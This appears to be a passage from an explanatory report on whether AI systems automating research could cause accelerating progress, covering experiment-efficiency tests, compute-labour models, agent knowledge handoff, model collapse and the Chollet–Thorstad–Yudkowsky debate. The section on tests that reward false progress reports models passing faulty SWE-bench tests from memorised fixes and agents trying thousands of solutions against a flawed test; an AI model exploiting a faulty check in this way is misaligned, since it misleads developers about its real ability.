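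*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most direct test of how much time good judgement can save. It tested AI models and 24 human experts on eight research problems, such as how to choose training data. Participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote the code for everyone. Each attempt could use one powerful processor for up to 40 hours, running one experiment at a time. If a model needed 20 hours to reach a score that took the best human expert 40, it counted as twice as efficient.

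The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. In the 100-day example, the same saving would cut the 10 days of experiments to 4.3 and make the whole cycle 19 times faster instead of 9. Since December 2025, the efficiency of leading models on this test has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before, so they now reach a good human result much sooner. But their final results, measured against the experts', have improved no faster than before.

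Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback that fit on one processor, so the saving may be smaller for a large training run. They also warn that running experiments faster is not equivalent to having a larger computer. Faster experiments let a researcher learn from more rounds of results in the same time, while extra processors only allow more experiments in each round.

Other tests suggest that agents still waste computing power but also benefit from having more of it. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents typically stopped improving after about nine hours, then spent much of their time on retries and near-identical experiments. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares repeated runs by the same agent and model, and finds that runs using more of their computing budget tended to score higher. The 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the budget all completed the full 40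 experiments, but with methods that needed less computing power. This does not prove that those methods caused the lower scores, since agents may also have used more computing power when a search was going well.

At the level of whole companies, economists ask how far thinking and computing can stand in for each other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for research effort $F$, which depends on computing power $K$ and mental labour $L$:

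$$F = \left[\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The weight $\gamma$ sets how much computing matters relative to thinking. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one can replace the other. If $\sigma$ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a fixed amount of computing, but if it is below 1, the fixed amount of computing limits how high research effort can go. The next table uses invented values, with equal weights and computing power held constant.

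| Increase in mental labour | Research effort if $\sigma = 2$ | Research effort if $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 30 times | 1.98 times |
| 10,000 times | 2,550 times | just under 2 times |

Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries in that period. If companies responded by using far more computing per employee, that suggests they could substitute it for labour. This approach gave a $\sigma$ of 2.58, which implies that thinking could replace a lot of computing.

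The second model counts how many experiments a company can afford to run at close to the size of its largest models. Because those models kept growing, each experiment became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. This model's estimate of $\sigma$ is about zero, which means extra thinking achieves almost nothing without more large experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that research computing was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The second model therefore assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. When they calculated the price of computing differently, the first model's estimate of $\sigma$ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the level at which thinking can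 make up for a shortage of computing.

Later work has not settled the matter. Tadepalli's model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing for experiments and training, so his results cannot show whether such shortages would stop an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how they divide their research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers, which would replace Whitfill and Wu's weakest assumption with real figures. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised experiments, which could directly measure how much extra thinking helps when researchers have no extra computing power.

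## How AI systems share, keep and lose what they learn

A company that has trained one AI system to do good research can run a thousand copies the same day, if it has enough computers. An AI system's knowledge lies in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and a computer can copy these without the errors people make when they learn from one another. But Henrich's model of cultural evolution implies that exact copying prevents improvement as well as loss, so a thousand new copies contain no more knowledge than one. Anything new must come from what they learn afterwards, which is much harder to keep.

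Companies usually leave a model's weights unchanged between training runs. So if an agent spends a day finding out why an experiment keeps crashing, it holds the answer only in its context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. Unless someone saves the answer, it is lost when the session ends, and the next copy has to find it again.

### Notes, training data and successors

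The quickest remedy is to save text. An agent can write notes in a shared file or add them to a database that other agents search. It can also pass on a full record of what it has seen and done. Genewein and colleagues point out that a computer can copy an AI system's memory as exactly as its weights, so a new copy can continue where another stopped. But the record of a long project eventually becomes too long for the context window, and the agent then has to summarize it.

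Developers can also train the knowledge into the weights by adding the agents' best work to the training data. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go this way. It searched for good moves, trained its network to pick those moves without searching, and then searched again with the improved network. Copies of the same model can even pool their learning directly, as people cannot, by averaging the changes that each copy's experience would make to the weights. But training takes longer than writing a note, and it can damage older skills.

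A successor with a different design usually can't use the old weights. It learns what earlier models knew mainly from the text, code and examples they left behind, much as people learn from authors they never met. *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025) describes a system that combines several of these methods. Its agents store their best solutions in a shared memory, and each agent then trains on them.

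Genewein and colleagues think that the culture of very advanced AI systems could eventually develop much faster than human culture, because speech and writing limit how much of their knowledge people can pass on. Today's agents also rely mostly on writing to share what they learn, so it matters a lot how well they write.

### What a chain of agents forgets

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much knowledge one agent passes on when it briefs the next. Liu built 56 small puzzle worlds with hidden rules. One shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and the player has to work out that two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials. The model Liu used to check the puzzles reached the goal in 0.6% of attempts without help and in 95.8% after reading a statement of the rules of at most 300 characters. A note of that length could therefore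 hold everything a player needed.

Six models then played each puzzle for eight rounds, with a different layout every time. In one version, a single agent played all eight rounds and remembered everything. In the other, eight agents played one round each, and each left a 300-character note for the next. With every model, the chain of agents did worse than the single agent, losing between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from experience. With four of the six models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent did in its fourth round.

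To find out where the loss came from, Liu added two more versions. Let $M$ be the score of the single agent and $R$ the score of the ordinary chain. In the first extra version, with score $F$, each new agent read the complete record of earlier rounds. In the second, with score $C$, each new agent received only a 300-character note, but the writer of the note had read the complete record. The loss then splits into three parts:

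$$M - R = (M-F) + (F-C) + (C-R)$$

These are the losses from changing the agent, shortening the record once, and writing each summary from the previous one. The next table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten puzzles where it lost the most.

| What the agent has to go on | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Its own memory of every round ($M$) | 4.24 |
| The complete record of other agents' rounds ($F$) | 4.29 |
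| A short note written from the complete record ($C$) | 3.47 |
| A short note written from the last note and one round ($R$) | 1.65 |

Summarising earlier summaries caused 70% of the loss, and changing the agent caused none. Liu picked these ten puzzles because the losses were large, so the figures overstate the usual effect. Across all 56 puzzles, access to the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points that this model lost.

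Liu's explanation is that some rules become clear only after several rounds. A blinking lamp may mean nothing to the agent that sees it in round two, so that agent leaves it out of its note, and the agent in round five never gets the clue. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes support this. If a note stated a rule correctly, the next note did too 89% of the time, but a rule missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time. When a note contained a mistake, the next one repeated it in 60% of cases and corrected it in 16%. The workers who first made Fogbank similarly couldn't record an impurity because they didn't know it mattered.

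Asking the agents for more careful notes made little difference, but longer notes helped a good deal. Keeping the raw record and writing every summary from it worked best. This is easy for AI systems, because a computer can log everything they do, but impossible for most human experience. *TerraLingua* (2026) similarly argues that agents need lasting records to build up a culture over the long term, but that records alone are not enough.

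The puzzles are small and artificial, and Liu does not claim that agents lose as much in real work. In an earlier experiment by Tessler and colleagues, chains of people who left each other messages about video games learned about as fast as individuals who kept playing. Comparing the two experiments does not prove that people are better at handing over knowledge, because Liu's agents faced a new layout each round and couldn't just pass on a successful route.

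Other experiments have looked for cumulative culture among AI agents. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents invented languages and passed some of them on to new agents, including agents that could not have built such a language alone. That meets part of the definition of cumulative culture, but *GlossoGen* claims only that current models have the foundations for it.

Selection over several generations can also take different models in opposite directions. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment in which Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a game about giving to others. After each of ten generations, the more successful half survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o and did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5. The experiment had no comparison group in which survival did not depend on success, so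 some of the change may have come from how the models tend to rewrite strategies.

### Are a thousand copies a research community?

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that major discoveries come from groups whose members think differently from one another. In their example, early studies seemed to support the theory that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, and an influential 1954 study appeared to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept pursuing the bacterial theory, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published strong evidence for it. A thousand copies of one model, all weighing the early evidence in the same way, might all have dropped the correct theory.

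A simple calculation shows what a shared blind spot costs. Suppose there is a probability $b$ that a model's training has left it unable to solve a given problem at all. If it has no such gap, each copy solves the problem with probability $p$. The chance that at least one of $N$ copies succeeds is

$$P = (1-b)\left[1-(1-p)^N\right]$$

If $b$ is 30% and $p$ is 5%, a hundred copies succeed about 70% of the time, and a million copies do no better. Fifty copies each of two models with unrelated gaps would succeed about 87% of the time. These figures are invented. Real models probably have overlapping gaps because their developers train them on much of the same text.

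Singer and Garzino Demo suggest several ways to increase variety among AI agents. The easiest is to make each copy's output more random. Developers can also give the copies different roles, such as an economist and a political theorist who examine the same crisis. Models with different training data or architectures provide the deepest variety, because they are less likely to make the same mistakes. The agents also need some separation. One group could publish its finished results for another to replicate without seeing how the first group worked, much like Derex and Boyd's partly connected groups. Disagreement should be easier for AI agents than for people, since it causes no personal friction.

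This case rests on research about human groups and on mathematical models, with no direct test on AI researchers. It relies partly on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page that diverse groups can outperform groups of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson has argued that the theorem has little to do with real groups. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question whether copies of one model with different instructions can achieve more together than separately.

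Some variety may already exist inside a single model, in the internal debates that Evans and colleagues cite. The evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which studied the text that reasoning models write before they answer. On 8,262 problems, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B produced such debates far more often than similar models without training in reasoning, even when Kim and colleagues controlled for the length of the text.

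They then tested whether this internal conversation improves the answers. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they artificially strengthened a pattern of activity linked to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" Accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When they pushed the activity in the opposite direction, accuracy fell to 23.8%. In a further experiment, small models began to question themselves more, even though they were rewarded only for correct, properly formatted answers.

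The steering result comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle. The stronger signal also made the model check its work more often, which explains part of the gain. The different voices share one set of weights, so Singer and Garzino Demo's objection still applies. If a model has never learned about a chemical reaction, none of its voices will know about it either. An internal debate can catch mistakes in how a model uses its knowledge, but it is a poor substitute for a colleague who knows different things.

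Large numbers of agents don't organise themselves into a research community. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) posted 2,158 very hard exam questions on MoltBook, a social network with more than two million AI agents. Agents commented on only 35 of them (1.6%). The comments included a correct answer to 0.19% of all the questions, while two leading models working alone answered 7.0% and 15.7% correctly. Even on the 35 questions that drew comments, the discussions did worse than either model.

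The agents' main failing was ignoring one another. Li and colleagues also posted 103 easy mathematics problems, scattering the facts needed to solve each one across several comments. Ninety-three of these posts got no reply from other agents, but agents that tried to solve a problem were right 11 times out of 12. MoltBook gives its agents no shared goal and little reason to help, so it is a poor guide to how an organised team would perform. Anthropic's alignment agents, which worked on one problem and shared their findings, succeeded as a team. Evans and colleagues therefore want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves.

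### When models learn from other models

As AI systems write more of the text on the internet, later systems train on more AI-written text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second model on the first one's output, and so on for several generations. The text got steadily worse. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

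Rare things disappear first. Suppose one sentence in a thousand contains a certain dialect word, and the next model learns from a sample of a thousand sentences. The chance that the sample misses the word is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, and once a generation has missed it, no later one can learn it. Common things also become more uniform. If each generation estimates a bell curve from $M$ examples that the previous one produced, then after $n$ generations the average variance, a measure of spread, is

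$$\sigma_n^2 = \sigma_0^2\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^n$$

With 100 examples per generation, only about 37% of the original variance remains after 100 generations.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers have no reason to throw away the original human text. They compared the two policies in a simple statistical model. If the error in the first generation is $E$ and each new batch of data replaces the last, the error after $n$ generations is $nE$, which grows without limit. If developers add each new batch to everything they already have, the error stays below

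$$E\left(1+\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{9}+\tfrac{1}{16}+\dots\right) = \frac{\pi^2}{6}E \approx 1.64E$$

They found the same contrast in language models trained on short stories and in models that generate images or molecules. Shumailov and colleagues had also seen much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original data in every generation.

Later work suggests that keeping the old data prevents the worst harm but not all of it. Training on a growing collection takes more and more computing. When Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues limited each model to a fixed amount of training on it in *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), performance declined gradually instead of collapsing. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues showed mathematically that even one artificial example in a thousand can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser's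 result because an error can stay below a limit without shrinking.

All of these experiments used mostly unfiltered model output. Companies can instead keep only the output that passes a check. AlphaZero could learn from its own games because the rules determine who has won. A model can learn from programs written by other models in the same way, if the test for a good program is sound.

### Tests that reward false progress

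SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard measure of AI programming. It consists of 500 real bugs in open-source software, with automatic tests to check whether a model has fixed each one. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems (16% of the whole set), had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

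A test can be faulty because it requires a detail that the problem never mentions, such as a particular function name. A programmer who fixes the bug but uses another name will fail, while a model trained on the original fix may reproduce the name from memory and pass. OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A company that chose its models by this score would partly be selecting for memory, and could mistake a rising score for growing skill. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. In a 2026 audit, it also found faults in SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of similar problems.

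Bad tests mislead people too, for example when universities reward scientists for the number of papers they publish. A faulty automatic test can do damage faster, because an agent may try thousands of solutions against it in a night. If developers then train on the solutions that passed, every copy of the next model learns the same flawed behavior. Fast cycles therefore make checking the test more important.

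### What AI does to the variety of human ideas

Human learning also depends on variety, which AI may reduce. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, added AI to Henrich's model. They assume that AI helps people get closer to the best example, which lowers $\alpha$, but also makes their results more alike, which lowers $\beta$. In one comparison, asking AI for advice but doing the work oneself lowers $\alpha$ by 20% and $\beta$ by 5%, while letting AI do the work halves both.

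The next table applies these percentages to a group of 1,000 learners, with $\alpha$ at 7 and $\beta$ at 1 before anyone uses AI.

| Use of AI | How far the average learner falls short of the best person | Change in skill per generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.42 | +0.48 |
| Advice only | 5.05 | +1.51 |
| AI does the work | 3.21 | +0.24 |

People who let AI do the work come closest to matching the current best example, so others have good reason to do the same. But when everyone in a group lets AI do the work, the group improves only half as fast as it would without AI, because few people produce anything unusual enough to beat the current best. In simulations by Zhong and colleagues, groups that let AI do the work were ahead at first, but groups that used it for advice overtook them after 18 generations.

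In simulations where anyone could copy anyone, the habit of letting AI do the work spread through the entire population. Using AI for advice won only when people learned mainly within their own group, and in one set of simulations it then won more than 90% of the time. Learning within groups gave those that kept their variety time to pull ahead before the habit of letting AI do the work reached them.

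The outcome depends heavily on the assumed percentages. If letting AI do the work reduced $\beta$ by only 20%, the group in the table would improve by 2.49 per generation, faster than with any other use of AI. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks strong empirical support. They also note that AI might speed up the rounds of human learning, which could make up for some of the lost variety.

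*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But research that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and the scientists doing it engaged with one another's work 22% less. One likely reason is that AI works best where data is already plentiful, which draws researchers towards established questions.

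As in the model by Zhong and colleagues, a habit that helps individual researchers may narrow what the group explores. The study cannot prove that AI caused either effect, because ambitious or well-funded scientists may be more likely both to use AI and to prefer popular topics. Most of the papers predate AI agents that could plan and run experiments. The scientists in the study mainly used AI to analyse data. Agents that help to choose the questions could narrow research further, or widen it if developers build in enough variety.

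## Whether each round of research speeds up the next

A discovery can make later ones easier, as the microscope did for biology, but it also leaves one fewer easy discovery to make. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones put both effects into a single equation, which economists now use to study AI as well as whole economies:

$$\text{new ideas per year} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the stock of ideas, $L$ is the number of researchers, and $\delta$ is a constant that sets overall productivity. The exponent $\lambda$, usually between 0 and 1, allows for the stepping-on-toes effect. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder it gets to raise the stock by a given percentage as the stock grows. It reflects the balance between the help researchers get from earlier ideas and the fishing-out effect, where later discoveries take more effort because people made the easier ones first.

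Suppose a field has 100 ideas and its researchers add 5 a year, so it grows by 5%. The next table shows how many ideas the same number of researchers would add each year once the field has 200.

| $\beta$ | New ideas per year | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 14.1 | 7.1% |
| 0 | 10 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 3.5% |
| 1 | 5 | 2.5% |

If $\beta$ is negative, research speeds up without any extra researchers. If it is positive, growth slows down unless the number of researchers keeps rising. Steady growth then requires

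$$\text{growth of } A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times \text{growth of } L$$

The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is the return to research. If it is 3, the stock of ideas doubles three times whenever research effort doubles once.

### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) assumed that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, so a larger population has more ideas. For most of history, better technology fed more people, who then had more ideas. In the simplest version of his model, the population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, so a population twice as large takes half as long to double. Kremer found that estimates of world population roughly fit this pattern from prehistory until the 1960s.

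He also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa together had by far the most people and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. Nobody was left on tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland. The model predicts this order. But five regions is a small sample, the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could farm, and the early population figures are largely guesses.

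The loop between technology and population ended when birth rates fell in richer countries. Since then, the number of researchers has grown mainly because societies have trained and paid more of them. Kremer's model can therefore explain why growth accelerated for thousands of years and then stopped accelerating, even if ideas had not become harder to find.

### What it takes to keep a field growing

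Ideas seem to have become harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared research effort with results in several industries, products and firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), and found that research productivity was falling sharply in all of them. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years or so takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If the speed of progress is proportional to the number of researchers ($\lambda = 1$), a research workforce the size of 1971's would have needed about 36 years by 2014 for a doubling that once took two.

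Chips nevertheless had a high return to research. An 18-fold increase in research effort is about 4.2 doublings, and chip density doubled about 21 times in the same period, so each doubling of effort brought about five doublings of density. Research productivity can therefore fall for decades while progress remains very fast, as long as someone pays for the extra researchers.

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives similar figures for medicine and farming. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on farm research by more than 60%, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The fishing-out effect is probably not the only cause of the decline in medicine, because regulators also began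 to require larger and more expensive trials.

To compare these fields with AI, we need a measure of software progress. The usual one is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability. If a new training method achieves an old result with half the computation, efficiency has doubled. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites Epoch AI's estimate that algorithmic efficiency for language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

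| Field | Measure | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | US life expectancy, 1950–2000 | about 0.25% |
| Farming | US corn yield per acre, 1960–2015 | about 2% |
| Chips | Transistors on a chip, 1971–2014 | about 41% |
| Language models | Algorithmic efficiency, 2012–2023 | about 180% |

The rows are not fully comparable. An acre of corn can turn only a limited amount of sunlight into grain, and a 2% longer life is worth far more to most people than a 2% denser chip. Life expectancy also depends on food, smoking and clean water. Algorithmic efficiency can rise a thousandfold without adding any new ability, if the same tasks simply take less computation. AI is also a much younger field, and part of its improvement came from larger computers that made new methods worth using.

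Research effort in semiconductors grew by about 7% a year, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort at leading AI companies has roughly tripled every year. Since algorithmic efficiency has also roughly tripled each year, AI has had about one doubling of efficiency for each doubling of effort, compared with five for chips. On these figures, AI software has improved quickly because companies have rapidly expanded research.

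### Chollet's case against an explosion

François Chollet thinks the history of science is good evidence against an intelligence explosion. In a 2017 essay, he argued that civilisation already improves itself, because people have always used their tools to make better tools. Science has gained more researchers and better equipment over time, but in his view its progress has been linear. He argued that physics, for example, made no more progress between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950. He expected smarter AI to join this process without changing it, as books and computers had.

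Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, had already supported this with a simple simulation. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each chooses the most valuable set of discoveries that can be made with one career's effort. On average, the first researcher contributes 801 points of importance, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that discoveries become exponentially less important, so exponentially growing resources produce only linear progress.

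His figures fit this conclusion poorly. If the drop from 801 to 310 had continued at the same rate, the third researcher would have contributed about 120 points, half the actual figure. The simulation supports the fishing-out effect well, but it is weak evidence for the exact rate of decline, on which his conclusion depends.

He then imagined an AI that uses each discovery to make the next one faster. Its progress still slowed to nothing, because he assumed that each discovery was worth a fixed fraction of the last. The total value of all discoveries was therefore finite, and so was the speed the AI could gain from them. In Jones's equation, $\beta$ imposes no such limit. Chollet recognised that progress could be exponential for a while if a field contained enough large discoveries. He accepted that new fields open up, but assumed that they too become exponentially less valuable. He had no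 data for this and told readers to treat the model as something from "a random blog".

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered the 2017 essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by MIRI, the institute he co-founded. He agreed that many things improve themselves if any helpful feedback counts as self-improvement, but pointed out that some feedback loops run much faster than others. In a nuclear bomb, for example, each neutron releases more. He also objected that the world economy has grown exponentially, so self-improving systems are not limited to linear growth.

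Chollet and Yudkowsky may be describing the same history on different scales. If knowledge grows by 2% a year, progress is linear when each doubling counts as one step (a logarithmic scale) and exponential when measured by output. We can't tell from either description whether growth would accelerate if researchers improved along with their discoveries.

Yudkowsky largely agreed that recent science has advanced linearly, but he blamed inefficient institutions and the need for every new scientist to learn everything from the beginning. AI systems can avoid much of that learning because developers can copy them. Inefficient institutions seem less convincing as an explanation for the whole slowdown, since chip companies faced intense competition and still needed 18 times as many researchers.

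He also doubted that groups are much more capable than their best members. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat thousands of players who discussed their moves online with help from four strong young players. One good mind can outperform a large group at a given moment. But Kasparov had learned from centuries of other people's chess, so the game is poor evidence that a single mind could do without collective learning.

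His best argument is that if AI researchers could think a thousand times as fast, AI would progress perhaps 50 times as fast, even though their experiments would hold them back. The figure of 50 is a guess, but the true figure would have to be close to 1 for Chollet to be right that brains were never a significant bottleneck.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad criticizes the claim that AI will keep improving at an accelerating rate until it is thousands of times more intelligent than people. He considers this so unlikely in advance that it needs exceptionally strong evidence. That standard is fair for a claim of growth over many orders of magnitude, but less so for a claim of a few years of unusually fast progress. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not stop research from going somewhat beyond what we know now.

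He argues that AI researchers cannot escape the fishing-out effect, because it comes from the problem and not from whoever is trying to solve it. This is right, but research could still accelerate, depending on whether research effort grows quickly enough to make up for the effect.

Thorstad's dispute with the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates this. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom assumed that a constant amount of research had kept doubling computers' capability, which means a $\beta$ of 0. Thorstad points out that research effort on chips had risen 18-fold. But the chip figures imply a $\beta$ of only about 0.2 if $\lambda$ is 1. If better chips had themselves provided research effort in proportion to their density, progress would still have accelerated.

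Thorstad has a better argument against that proportionality. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear improvement on the usual measures in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Some of these measures understate growth, as the Elo scale does in chess. Still, if a large increase in computing produces only slightly better researchers, the feedback loop could be weak even where theory predicts explosive growth.

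Thorstad also criticises the philosopher David Chalmers, who thought that a 10% gain in intelligence would probably allow more than a 10% improvement in the next system. Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing, though only somewhat more able than an average person, helped design the computer. Thorstad answers that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. His remaining objections, physical limits and bottlenecks, make it nearly certain that growth will eventually slow but do not show how soon.

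### When AI supplies the researchers

In Jones's equation, the number of researchers normally comes from outside. Suppose instead that AI does all the research, and that software twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. If $K$ is computing power, the number of researchers becomes $L = K \times A$. The equation then changes to

$$\text{new ideas per year} = \delta (KA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta K^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

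and dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate, $\delta K^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$. With computing power fixed, growth speeds up if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, which means a return to research above 1. This is self-sustaining acceleration: AI progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. Kremer's model contains the same loop, with food and population in place of software and AI researchers.

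Forethought gives an example in which an AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, software is efficient enough to run two AI researchers on the same computer. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, they take 2, 1.5 and then about 1.1 months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, though by Ord's theorem this could happen only if there were no limit to how short the cycles could become.

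In their Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to find out which of these cases real AI research resembles. They used estimates, mostly by Epoch AI, of how many times efficiency doubled each time research effort doubled.

| Field | Central estimate of the return to research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
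| Solving logic problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson rely most on image recognition, but even there the plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both fading progress and acceleration. They think the true return for AI software is higher, roughly 1 to 4, because the estimates leave out new abilities and improvements made after the main training. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power grew throughout the period and may have made many of the discoveries possible.

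These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and the final range doesn't settle whether each round of research would speed up the next. Suppose software takes one month to become twice as good. At a return of 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the first three take seven months and the fourth takes another eight. At a return of 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and infinitely many would fit into about three and a half months. Progress can be fast for a while even if it is slowing down. At a return of 0.7, software would become about 32 times as good in the first 300 days.

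The estimates for image recognition also measure the cost of training a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running each one. The two costs often fall together, but a new training method could halve the cost of producing a model without making each copy any cheaper to run.

The adjustment for fixed computing power could also be far too small. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who estimate that training methods improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Much algorithmic progress therefore seems to help only those who have large computers. In an extreme case, with training computation $T$, capability is

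$$C = \min(A,T) \times T$$

If $T$ stays at 100, better algorithms raise capability only until $A$ also reaches 100. After that, even a company that had automated all its research would have to wait for more computers before capability could rise further.

### The strength of the whole loop

Eth and Davidson assume that efficiency turns directly into research labour. Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate each link between the two. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. If 1% more algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 2%, and each 1% of capability raises research effort by 0.3%, then 1% more efficiency raises research effort by 0.6%. To get the strength of the loop, we multiply the elasticities and then multiply the result by the return to research. Self-sustaining acceleration requires

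$$\text{return to research} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

where $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency and $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the response of research effort to capability.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Based on past models, doubling training computation seems to add about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same. On their scale, this makes $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ about 6.5.

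The loop is therefore strong enough if $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is above $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, which means each point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Over 4.5 points, that compounds to roughly a doubling, so with a return to research of 1, software that is twice as efficient must double the amount of research a company gets done. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so at the threshold, switching to it from Opus 4.7 would make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

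To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In the survey that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

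Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and the evidence behind it is weak. They think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. It also covers only what staff could do with AI. Research depends on computing power for experiments too, so total research effort must have risen less. Finally, the fourfold figure comes from a survey about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the difference between two other models. The first two problems make the loop look stronger than it is, and the third could bias the result either way.

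An average can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each of those points would have added about 19%, and the loop would already be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising, because AI systems have only recently become able to do substantial research.

The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Published figures for how fast algorithmic efficiency grows range from 2.5-fold a year for the training methods of the largest models to 10-fold a year for all kinds of software improvement. The next table shows the same calculation for each figure, assuming research effort triples every year.

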